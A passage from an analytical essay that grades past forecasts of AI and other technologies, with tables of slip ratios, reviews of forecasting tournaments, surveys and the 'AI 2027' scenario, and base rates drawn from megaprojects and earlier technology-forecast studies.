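| Good: an ultraintelligent machine | 1970 | 1984–2004 | Capability | Not reached by late 2026 | At least 56 ÷ 34 = 1.6 |
| Survey of computer scientists: adult human intelligence | 1972 | 2022 | Capability | Not clearly reached by late 2026 | At least 54 ÷ 50 = 1.1 |
| Fifth Generation: conversational computers in wide use | 1981 | 1990s | Impact | Reached soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 | 41 ÷ 18 = 2.3 |
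| Fifth Generation: a parallel inference machine | 1982 | 1992 | Deliverable | Built by 1992 | About 1 |
| Hut: a computer that beats people at Go | 1997 | 2097 or later | Capability | AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016 | At most 19 ÷ 100 = 0.2 |
| Coulom: a computer that beats the best Go players | 2014 | 2024 | Capability | AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016 | 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 |

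## How AI forecasts made since 2021 have turned out

In recent years researchers have collected many AI forecasts before the outcomes were known, often from people with expertise or a good forecasting record. These are a fairer sample than famous predictions such as Simon's and Minsky's. Most of the capability forecasts that have come due were too cautious. Predictions about AI's effects on jobs and industries have a more mixed record, and several famous ones failed.

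### Todd's comparison

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing company hype. After 18 months, Todd (2026) reviewed his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies were the main group to overestimate progress, though only slightly. What they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

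That is a slip ratio of between 1 and 3, which looks little better than fusion's. But these promises covered very short periods, and the longest delay Todd describes is a year. A forecaster can't use his rule of thumb to work out whether a company leader's five-year prediction will slip by one year or ten.

Todd's own forecasts mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In August 2025 he joined an expert panel and predicted that the best AI system would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. The best score reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23 per cent on a test of competitive programming by the end of 2026, but AI systems had already scored 53 per cent by the end of 2025. For three other forecasts, the results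 fell within the ranges he gave, although one of these forecasts, for AI companies' revenue, may prove too high.

He blames two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and because he wasn't sure the faster trend would last, he often made forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how test scores grow. In the early stages, going from 2 to 4 per cent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20, so anyone who expects a fixed number of extra points each year will predict much too slow a rise.

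Todd was judging a contest he had taken part in, and he chose which results to discuss. The larger problem is that the forecasts were not independent. As with the COVID-19 vaccine forecasts, a single run of fast progress exceeded nearly all of them, so their shared miss is weaker evidence of a lasting bias than it appears.

### Tournaments, panels and surveys

A tournament that began in 2022 covers a longer period and a wider range of subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and related technologies. Of the 38 questions settled so far, four were about AI's performance on tests, and the table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

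| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If superforecasters give outcomes a 10 per cent chance, about one in ten should happen. Here all four happened, but the results are related, so they don't count as four separate errors.

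The same people were far too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 600,000, but the actual figure was 10,000. Their pessimism did not extend to all new technology, so a single correction applied to all their forecasts would have made one set worse. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that extended existing trends.

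People who followed AI closely forecast more accurately over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. Their forecasts were too low for a test of hacking skill (62 per cent, against a result of 82) and too high for SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix real software (88 against 81). Todd's "almost everyone" is therefore too strong, at least for 2025.

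There is little evidence that this record makes these people's AGI dates more trustworthy. In the AI Digest survey, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast test scores about as well as those who expected them later. The 2022 tournament likewise found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and views about long-term risks.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Todd joined, also belongs to the Forecasting Research Institute. It repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. One question was about the longest software tasks that AI can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by how long they would take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the experts' median forecast for the end of the year as 3.4 hours.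 On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers in much larger numbers. Its *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. Together they gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the date from the 2022 round. Fusion's expected date, by contrast, moved later for two decades.

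The researchers' answers also depended heavily on the wording. When they were asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, their date for even odds was 2116, 69 years later than their date for a question that described nearly the same thing. The gap suggests that many respondents had no firm view. Their dates are a poor basis for a forecast, whether they are too early or too late.

### Mathematics in 2026

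The largest errors were in mathematics. According to Todd, the more than 1,000 researchers in the December 2024 survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem. The question's example was the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. People had solved only one of them.

Twenty-one months later, in September 2026, an internal OpenAI system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. A fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a *singularity*, a point where the equations stop giving finite answers. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes this as the equations "blowing up". The question had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*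 (2026) includes a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to hundreds more problems, in 372 papers. One paper gives a way to compute the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, in fewer steps than the method engineers have used for decades, though only for inputs too large to matter in practice. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens wrote that one of the results had seemed "complete science fiction" to him. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the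 Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the Lean community has verified the proof, and quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that only a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof in 2035. If so, they had updated their forecasts far too little even after the results of September and October.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025, a year before AI first solved a Millennium problem, and collected written reasons along with the forecasts. The experts gave AI a 10 per cent chance of solving one of the problems, or substantially helping to, by 2027, a 20 per cent chance by 2030 and a 60 per cent chance by 2040.

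Many of the more doubtful forecasters took the outside view, pointing out that mathematicians had solved one problem out of seven in 25 years. If solutions arrive at random at an average rate of one every 25 years, the chance of another is about 9 per cent by the end of 2027 and 19 per cent by the end of 2030. Those figures almost match the experts' medians, as if AI would add very little to what mathematicians were already doing. The calculation is sound, but it applies the record of human mathematicians to a question about AI.

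Others gave low numbers partly because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, which they thought made an early date almost impossible whatever AI achieved. A third group doubted that the AI methods of the day could ever be creative enough. One expert wrote that AI could get new results from known techniques, but only ones that top mathematicians would find very easy. The claim about known techniques has held up better than the claim about difficulty. Roman Sauer, another of the mathematicians who responded to OpenAI's October release, recognised a favourite technique of his in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and he called the solutions deeply creative.

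Company leaders came much closer. In a January 2025 remark cited by LEAP's forecasters, Hassabis said his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, and gave a timeline of "a year or year and a half". The problem was later identified as Navier–Stokes, and a rival company produced the proof 20 months after his remark. By contrast, the president of the Clay Institute said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

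The 2054 date can't be taken as typical of long-range AI forecasts, because in 2026 a prediction for 2054 can be scored only if it came true early. Those that turn out to be right or too optimistic can't be scored until 2054. The failures in Armstrong and Sotala's data had the opposite bias, towards near dates. The 2022 tournament largely avoids both problems because its organisers fixed the questions and their closing dates in advance, and its results still showed that people had underestimated AI.

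### Grading "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) was the most detailed forecast, and it came from people who expected very fast progress. It described month by month how AI might automate its own development and reach superintelligence during 2027, and it included many figures that readers could check later.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, checked its predictions after the first year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the rate of change in each measure with the rate in the scenario, and found that overall progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised this figure to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent of the pace, a year's worth of predicted progress takes 1 ÷ 0.65 years, so the slip ratio is about 1.5. At 75 per cent it is about 1.3. For comparison, the MAUD Committee's estimate for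 the atomic bomb had a slip ratio of 1.6.

Individual results varied widely around the average. The scenario had AI's score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but the best system reached only 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue (its monthly revenue multiplied by 12) reached about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Counting each prediction separately, instead of grouping them by subject, raises the mean for 2025 from 65 to 75 per cent.

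In August, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent in another assessment, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It had dropped some older predictions, including the test scores for mid-2025, so part of the apparent improvement may come from no longer counting a miss. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later. That estimate rests on METR's rough judgement about one company.

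These are the forecasters' own grades, and outsiders might be harsher. But the scenario is a slightly unfair test of what its authors believed. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later, so if AGI arrives somewhat after 2027, they were not necessarily wrong.

### Predictions that came too early

A list of well-known public predictions gives a very different impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by September 2026, four of them as misses. The one that came true was the gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. Five cases are very few, and by its own account the site logs the "loudest" predictions, so its 20 per cent hit rate describes people who make headlines.

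Elon Musk made the least accurate forecast about capability. He said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and it wasn't. AI can now prove theorems that no mathematician could, but his claim was about intelligence in general, and it is still wrong with Todd's allowance of six to 18 months.

Musk's forecasts of driverless cars were worse. At a presentation for Tesla investors in April 2019, he said the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but no company has a fleet close to that size.

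Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Hospitals still need radiologists. Better image reading would not by itself make them unnecessary, because they also talk to patients and other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for diagnoses. A hospital would also need the agreement of regulators and insurers to replace them.

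Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. The AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss, along with Amodei's prediction in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Both predictions were too early for the economy as a whole, but at software companies they may have come true late. Anthropic's own staff estimated in April 2026 that AI had made their coding about four times as fast, but a METR study found a speed-up of only 4 to 20 per cent. METR thought its figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to join an experiment in which they would sometimes have to work without it. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites both numbers, and one of its authors settled on a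 twofold speed-up.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI companies, argues from misses like these that language models are unreliable in unfamiliar situations and that their makers promise more than such systems can deliver. At the start of 2025 he predicted that AGI would not arrive that year and that agents would be heavily hyped but remain unreliable outside narrow uses. He was right about AGI and mostly right about agents, with coding the main exception. But in July 2025, when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people who saw that progress coming. Marcus's argument about reliability is strongest where nobody can easily check an AI system's output. In mathematics a computer can check a proof, so a system can make many failed attempts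 and still find a proof that works.

Enthusiasts also sometimes expected capabilities to improve faster than they did. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonably good arguments for expecting a very large jump in AI's programming ability that year. Progress was only somewhat faster than before. The State of AI Report, an annual review that makes ten predictions for the following year, graded its 2025 set as two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

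### Do the misses cluster among claims about impact?

Forecasters have, to some extent, gone wrong about AI's effects in the world, which were the subject of the failed predictions about radiologists, robotaxis and agents. The AI Futures Project's largest error was about how much the public would worry about AI, and it also wrongly expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects by the middle of 2026. The AI Digest forecasters expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6 per cent did. According to Todd, AI has not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment, despite its new abilities. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results in mathematics, although he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas.

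But most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on GDP or employment by now. There may be early signs of change, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that large technology companies are hiring few early-career workers, and that some panel members see AI as a cause.

Revenue is the clearest exception. The AI Digest forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. Superforecasters expected $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even "AI 2027" forecast only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But *Situational Awareness*, a two-year scorecard of the former OpenAI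 researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 predictions, judged his revenue figure of about $100 billion to be well above what companies had reported by that spring.

The difference probably comes from who has to act. A company can buy an AI subscription in an afternoon, and its spending appears in the seller's revenue at once. A hospital that wants to do without radiologists has to reorganise its work and persuade people who have good reasons to be careful. Electricity was similarly slow to raise productivity in factories. If this explanation is right, claims about sales and use should come true soon after the capability arrives, and claims about jobs, health and growth much later.

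Panels and surveys supplied nearly all the capability forecasts here, while the failed predictions about impact came mainly from famous individuals. This makes it hard to tell how much of the worse record of impact claims is due to impact being slow and how much to who makes them. The surveys help a little, because the same people answered both kinds of question. Their forecasts were about right on test scores, far too low on revenue and too high on public concern, which suggests that impact is harder to predict but not that people always overestimate it.

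### Scoring the claims

The table groups the claims by kind. It leaves out correct forecasts of little change, such as Todd's on the economy, because they named no event to wait for. LEAP's date is when its experts' probabilities would pass 50 per cent, estimated from their figures for 2030 and 2040. "Above 1" and "below 1" mark claims where the direction of the error is clear but the date is not. The mathematics rows overlap, and the first two concern the same proof.

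| Who and what | Said | Due | Kind of claim | Outcome | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers' survey: AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | December 2024 | About 2054 | Capability | Navier–Stokes solved in September 2026 | 1.7 ÷ 29 = 0.06 |
| LEAP's experts: AI solves or helps solve a Millennium problem | August–September 2025 | About 2037 | Capability | Navier–Stokes solved in September 2026 | 1 ÷ 12 = 0.1 |
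| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath | August 2025 | End of 2026 | Capability | Passed by the end of 2025 | At most 5 ÷ 17 months = 0.3 |
| Tournament superforecasters: 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2022 | 2025 | Capability | Reached in July 2025 | None; a probability |
| AI Digest forecasters: 40% on FrontierMath | About January 2025 | End of 2025 | Capability | 40.7% | About 1 |
| AI Digest forecasters: 88% on SWE-bench Verified | About January 2025 | End of 2025 | Capability | 81% | Above 1 |
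| Hassabis: a Millennium problem close to solved | January 2025 | Mid-2026 | Capability | Solved by OpenAI in September 2026 | 20 ÷ 18 months = 1.1 |
| "AI 2027": overall pace of progress | April 2025 | 2025 to mid-2026 | Mostly capability | About 65% of the predicted pace, later 75% | 1.5, later 1.3 |
| Musk: AI smarter than any human | 2024 | End of 2025 | Capability | Missed; not clearly reached by late 2026 | Above 1 |
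| Hinton: no more need to train radiologists | 2016 | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | Impact | Not reached by late 2026 | At least 10 ÷ 10 = 1, or 2 from the earlier date |
| Musk: a million robotaxis | April 2019 | End of 2020 | Impact | Not reached by late 2026 | At least 7.6 ÷ 1.7 = 4.5 |
| Altman: agents change what companies produce | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Impact | Missed; arguably true of software in 2026 | Above 1 |
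| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Impact | Missed for code in general | Above 1 |
| AI Digest forecasters: 2% of Americans most worried about technology | About January 2025 | End of 2025 | Impact | About 0.6% | Above 1 |
| AI Digest forecasters: $16 billion revenue for three AI companies | About January 2025 | End of 2025 | Impact | $30.4 billion | Below 1 |
| "AI 2027": $38 billion revenue for the largest AI company | April 2025 | September 2026 | Impact | About $65 billion | Below 1 |

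## Base rates from the cases taken together

The tables on brain research, fusion, genome medicine, cancer, the quick successes and AI contain 76 claims, and a forecaster can pool 66 of them. Six of the other ten are not yet due. Two early AI predictions were too vague or too disputed to score, one tournament forecast gave only a probability, and the score for "AI 2027" measures the pace of progress rather than the date of an event.

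A few of the 66 cases are borderline. The 1976 fusion plan counts as unmet even though it never received the budgets it called for, because the aim is to estimate how long people wait for what scientists promise. The $100,000 genome, which was at most a year late, counts as on time. Four AI forecasts for 2025 missed their dates. Some may have come true since, but without a clear date for that, all four count as unmet.

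"Met on time" covers everything that happened by the due date, however early. Piet Hut's guess that computers might need a hundred years to win at Go therefore counts as met on time, though it was badly wrong. The table measures only whether people expected too much too soon, not how accurate they were overall.

| Kind of claim | Number | Met on time | Met late | Unmet by late 2026 | Median slip ratio |
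|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliverable | 9 | 7 (78%) | 2 (22%) | 0 | About 1 |
| Capability | 35 | 11 (31%) | 6 (17%) | 18 (51%) | At least 1.2 |
| Impact | 22 | 3 (14%) | 1 (5%) | 18 (82%) | At least 1.3 |
| All | 66 | 21 (32%) | 9 (14%) | 36 (55%) | At least 1.3 |

Claims about deliverables were met most often, and claims about impacts least often. All nine deliverables eventually arrived, compared with four of the 22 promised impacts. The two late deliverables were the MAUD Committee's uranium bomb and Margaret Heckler's HIV vaccine ready for testing. The three impact claims met on time were the Healthy People 2000 cancer target, which was very modest, and two forecasts of AI companies' revenue.

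Deliverables were on time more often than capabilities, even if the Moon landing and both claims about the uranium bomb are counted as capabilities. In that case, five of the six remaining deliverables were on time, compared with 13 of 38 capabilities. I tested this because whoever sorts the claims already knows how they turned out, which could affect how they classify a claim like the Moon landing that might fit either kind.

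The capability row mixes two groups with different records. Eleven of its claims came from surveys, forecasting panels and three individuals (Hut, Rémi Coulom and Benjamin Todd) who were not promising to achieve anything. Nine of these came true by the date, usually because progress was faster than the forecasters expected. The other 24 claims came from leaders, funders and enthusiasts. Only two of them came true on time, the $100,000 genome and Anthony Fauci's forecast of a COVID-19 vaccine. Six came true late, and 16 have not come true.

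That is a success rate of 8 per cent, no better than the rate for impact claims. So who made a claim may matter more than whether it concerned a capability or an impact. But all eleven forecasts in the better group are about COVID-19 vaccines or AI, and most date from 2014 or later, so the subject or the period could also explain the difference.

### How little a small sample fixes

Nine claims are too few to support a figure as exact as 78 per cent. Another accident like the Apollo fire of 1967 would have delayed the Moon landing past its deadline and cut the share to 67 per cent.

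A standard correction for small samples is the *rule of succession*, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century:

estimated chance = (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

The rule assumes, before any cases are seen, that every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. For deliverables met on time it gives (7 + 1) ÷ (9 + 2), or 73 per cent, which is close to the raw share of 78 per cent. The correction matters more when the raw share is near 0 or 100 per cent. All nine deliverables arrived eventually, so a forecaster who used the raw share would give the next one no chance of failing. The rule gives 10 ÷ 11, or 91 per cent, which leaves a 9 per cent chance that it never arrives.

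Under the same assumption, seven successes in nine give a 95 per cent chance that the underlying on-time rate for deliverables lies between 44 and 93 per cent. The corresponding interval for impact claims is 5 to 34 per cent. Both intervals are wide, but they don't overlap, so the difference between the two rates is probably not due to luck.

These intervals are too narrow because they treat every claim as a separate test. The 35 capability claims concern only about 15 separate outcomes, since five are about simulating a brain, four about a COVID-19 vaccine and six about general machine intelligence. Of the 22 impact claims, 12 concern genome medicine or American cancer deaths, and a single breakthrough in cancer treatment in the 1990s could have changed the outcomes of several of these claims. The interval for the capability claims' on-time rate is 19 to 48 per cent if the claims are independent,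 but widens to roughly 15 to 59 per cent if they contain only as much information as 15 independent cases.

### Goals that nobody has reached

More than half of the 66 claims are still unmet, or *censored* in statistical terms, so the medians use lower bounds for them, such as 1.7 for Henry Markram's simulated brain.

Leaving out the unmet goals would hide the longest delays. Among the 17 capability claims that have come true, the median ratio is about 1, which would suggest that capabilities usually arrive on schedule. Only four impact claims have come true, three of them early, so their median ratio is below 1. A forecaster who used only the claims that have come true would conclude that promised impacts tend to arrive early.

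Lower bounds still understate the delay for open goals, because they count only the time that has passed so far. The median for capabilities is now at least 1.2, and it will rise if the goals with the lowest bounds stay open.

Larger studies can also measure timing errors only for events that have happened. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), written for Open Philanthropy, checked 435 predictions from 16 documents, all made at least ten years ahead, and concluded that such forecasts are as likely to put an event too late as too early. After Mullins removed outliers, the sample had 58 forecasts based on expert opinion. Nineteen had come true, on average about six years sooner than predicted. Those 19 alone suggest that the experts were too cautious, but it would be odd to say that of the whole group when the other 39 forecasts had not come true. Some of the 39 were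 probably just wrong, rather than too early.

Flyvbjerg's class of roads also contained only completed projects. This matters little for roads, because governments usually finish the ones they start, but a class of completed fusion power stations would be empty.

### Which promises get counted

Famous failures, such as Herbert Simon's chess prediction, raise the share of claims that came true late or not at all. Famous successes lower that share, and the Moon landing probably makes the record for deliverables look better than it is.

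Programmes that end quietly make the failure rate look lower, the opposite effect to famous failures. When an agency drops a target from its annual plan, or a company rewords its website, there is often no announcement to find later. The National Cancer Institute's goal for 2000 is on record largely because a trade newsletter and two persistent critics wrote about it. Many abandoned goals had no such critics, so the true share of unmet promises could be higher than the table suggests, though nobody knows whether the missing failures outnumber the over-remembered ones.

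Due dates also distort the count. The table leaves out goals that are not yet due, but it includes three forecasts for 2037 or later (two about mathematics and one about Go) because AI met them early. Without those three, the share of capability claims met on time falls from 31 to 25 per cent.

The most important bias comes from how programmes win funding. Suppose a project will take 20 years, and five laboratories honestly estimate 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 years. Their average is exactly right, but a funder who picks the fastest proposal gets the laboratory that said 10, and the project ends with a slip ratio of 2. The Human Brain Project won its budget in a contest like this.

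Applicants who know how the contest works also have a reason to skew their estimates. Flyvbjerg (2014), in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, calls the result "survival of the unfittest" because the projects that look best on paper are those with the most understated costs and overstated benefits, so they disappoint most. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote in a 2013 newspaper column, "The first budget is really just a down payment," adding that nothing would win approval if people knew the real cost.

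Flyvbjerg notes that the size of the distortion varies widely between projects. A funder therefore can't correct for it by discounting every proposal equally, since the most exaggerated one would still rank first.

In large samples of projects, planners who are too hopeful about costs are usually too hopeful about benefits as well, so the errors add up. Some people defend overpromising with an argument the economist Albert Hirschman made in 1967. He argued that people take on hard projects only because they underestimate the difficulties, but that they also underestimate their ability to solve them, so the two errors roughly cancel. Flyvbjerg replies that Hirschman studied only 11 projects and admitted to a colleague that he had deliberately stressed unexpected successes.

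Hirschman's argument may apply better to science than to tunnels. A research programme that misses its goal can still produce something useful, as the Human Brain Project did with its atlas. That is a reason to fund the programme, but it gives a forecaster no reason to believe the programme's target date.

### Large construction and computing projects

Flyvbjerg has spent decades collecting figures on *megaprojects*, which typically cost a billion dollars or more. About nine in ten go over budget, and only about one in ten is on schedule. Early results from a study of dams showed an average delay of 45 per cent, a slip ratio of 1.45. At that rate, a dam planned for ten years would take 14 and a half. Nuclear projects are more prone to extreme delays. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) reports that a fifth of them took more than twice as long as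 planned.

Flyvbjerg also estimated that about one megaproject in a thousand meets its budget, its schedule and its promised benefits. He calculated this by multiplying three chances of one in ten, which is correct only if the three outcomes are independent. They aren't, because delays cause cost overruns, as Flyvbjerg points out in the same paper.

A larger database gives a better answer. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a strategy+business review of a 2023 book by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, describes more than 16,000 projects from 136 countries. It reports that 91.5 per cent went over budget, over schedule or both. The remaining 8.5 per cent kept to both, far more than the 1 per cent that multiplying the separate rates would predict. Fewer than 1 per cent of all projects also delivered their promised benefits, which is fewer than one in eight of those that met their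 budget and schedule.

This is evidence of the gap between deliverables and impacts. The Channel Tunnel, for example, opened and works well, but its revenues were half the forecast. However, deliverables were on time far less often in the large database than in the small table. Most projects in the database promised a defined object, and about a tenth were on schedule, compared with seven of the nine deliverables in the table.

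The larger sample is more trustworthy. The nine deliverables include two of the most famous successes in the history of science, and some of the others were modest, such as having genetic tests on sale by 2010. Megaprojects are an imperfect comparison for research, because builders usually know how to make what they have promised. But that should make builders more punctual than researchers, so it is little reason to trust the 78 per cent. A forecaster should expect a promised object to arrive, but probably late.

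These projects also show why a median is safer than an average. According to strategy+business, 18 per cent of computing projects exceed their budgets by more than half, and those overrun by 447 per cent on average. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) finds that extreme overruns are so large and frequent that the average never stabilises, however many projects one adds. Small samples tend to miss such extremes. The delays in the nuclear data are less extreme than the cost overruns, but an average slip ratio for the 66 claims would still depend heavily on a few rows, such as the promise to conquer cancer by 1976.

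### Past technology forecasts

Several researchers have scored large sets of technology predictions. The best-known set comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which listed 100 innovations as "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate them. Satellite broadcasts to the home and the widespread use of computers in business scored well, but human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives did not.

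Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that the experts judged about 45 per cent of the forecasts accurate. That seems respectable for a horizon of 33 years, but low given how confident Kahn and Wiener appear to have been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. They also listed "less likely" innovations and gave some of them odds as high as five to one on, or 83 per cent, so the items on the main list must have seemed likelier than that. Muehlhauser concludes that the two were hugely overconfident, but allows that their wording leaves some doubt.

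Forecasters of military technology seem to have done much better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 predictions for about 2020 from 1990s publications, one of them a novel, and asked ten US Army scientists to rate how far each had come true. The average score was 0.76, where 1 means entirely true.

The test was fairly easy to pass. A technology counted if someone, anywhere in the world, had built and tested a working system, even if no army had adopted it. One that arrived 15 years early counted as much as one that arrived on time. Kott and Perconti, who held senior posts at the Army's research laboratory, also left out technologies that the forecasters had failed to foresee.

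*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that forecasts become less accurate as their horizons lengthen. The paper came out of work for the US Defense Department that checked 310 forecasts and later 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). A forecast counted as a success if it missed the event's date by no more than 30 per cent of the horizon, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. Kott and Perconti report success rates of 38 to 39 per cent for horizons up to ten years and 14 per cent for longer ones.

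Mullins, who was also one of the researchers on that paper, used the same rule in 2018 and found no such drop:

| Study | Forecasts checked | Horizon | Share judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | 310, later 1,055 | Up to 10 years | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | As above | 11 years or more | 14% |
| Mullins | 47 | 10 years | 34% |
| Mullins | 128 | 11–20 years | 33% |
| Mullins | 260 | More than 20 years | 36% |
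| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–30 years | 76% (average score) |
| Albright, on Kahn and Wiener | 100 | 33 years | About 45% |

Hit rates in Mullins's study stayed level across horizons partly because the allowed error grew with the horizon. A 30-year forecast could miss by nine years and still count as a success, so long-range forecasts could match the hit rate of short-range ones with much larger errors in years. The results also depended heavily on which documents the study included. NASA's *Outlook for Space* scored 68 per cent, while a 1964 RAND Corporation study, based mostly on expert opinion, scored 16 per cent.

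The figures don't support Mullins's further claim that every forecasting method beat random guessing. Expert opinion succeeded 17 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for guessing. The statistical test checked whether a method was worse than guessing, and Mullins took the failure to show this as proof that the method was better.

Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, advises against drawing major conclusions from it. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* makes the broader criticism that old forecasts seldom came with probabilities and that nobody recorded how hard they were. Anyone can get a high score by making easy predictions, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion. Without some baseline, hit rates of 76 and 14 per cent may reflect differences in the questions more than in skill.

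The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran long forecasting tournaments on politics and economics, avoided most of these faults by fixing precise questions and answers in advance. He has written that experts' accuracy declined towards chance five years out. Open Philanthropy examined the scores and found a smaller decline than this suggests, and few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published his results. The evidence that accuracy drops suddenly at any particular horizon is therefore weak, though Fye and colleagues' result is a reason for more caution beyond ten years.

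None of these studies sorts forecasts into deliverables, capabilities and impacts, so they can support the pattern only indirectly. The highest score came from Kott and Perconti, who judged forecasts by whether a working system existed and deliberately ignored its adoption. In Mullins's study, 18 per cent of forecasts about the economy were right, compared with 37 per cent of forecasts about technology. Both results fit the idea that effects on society are harder to predict than technology, although most of the economic forecasts used scenarios, a method that also did poorly elsewhere.

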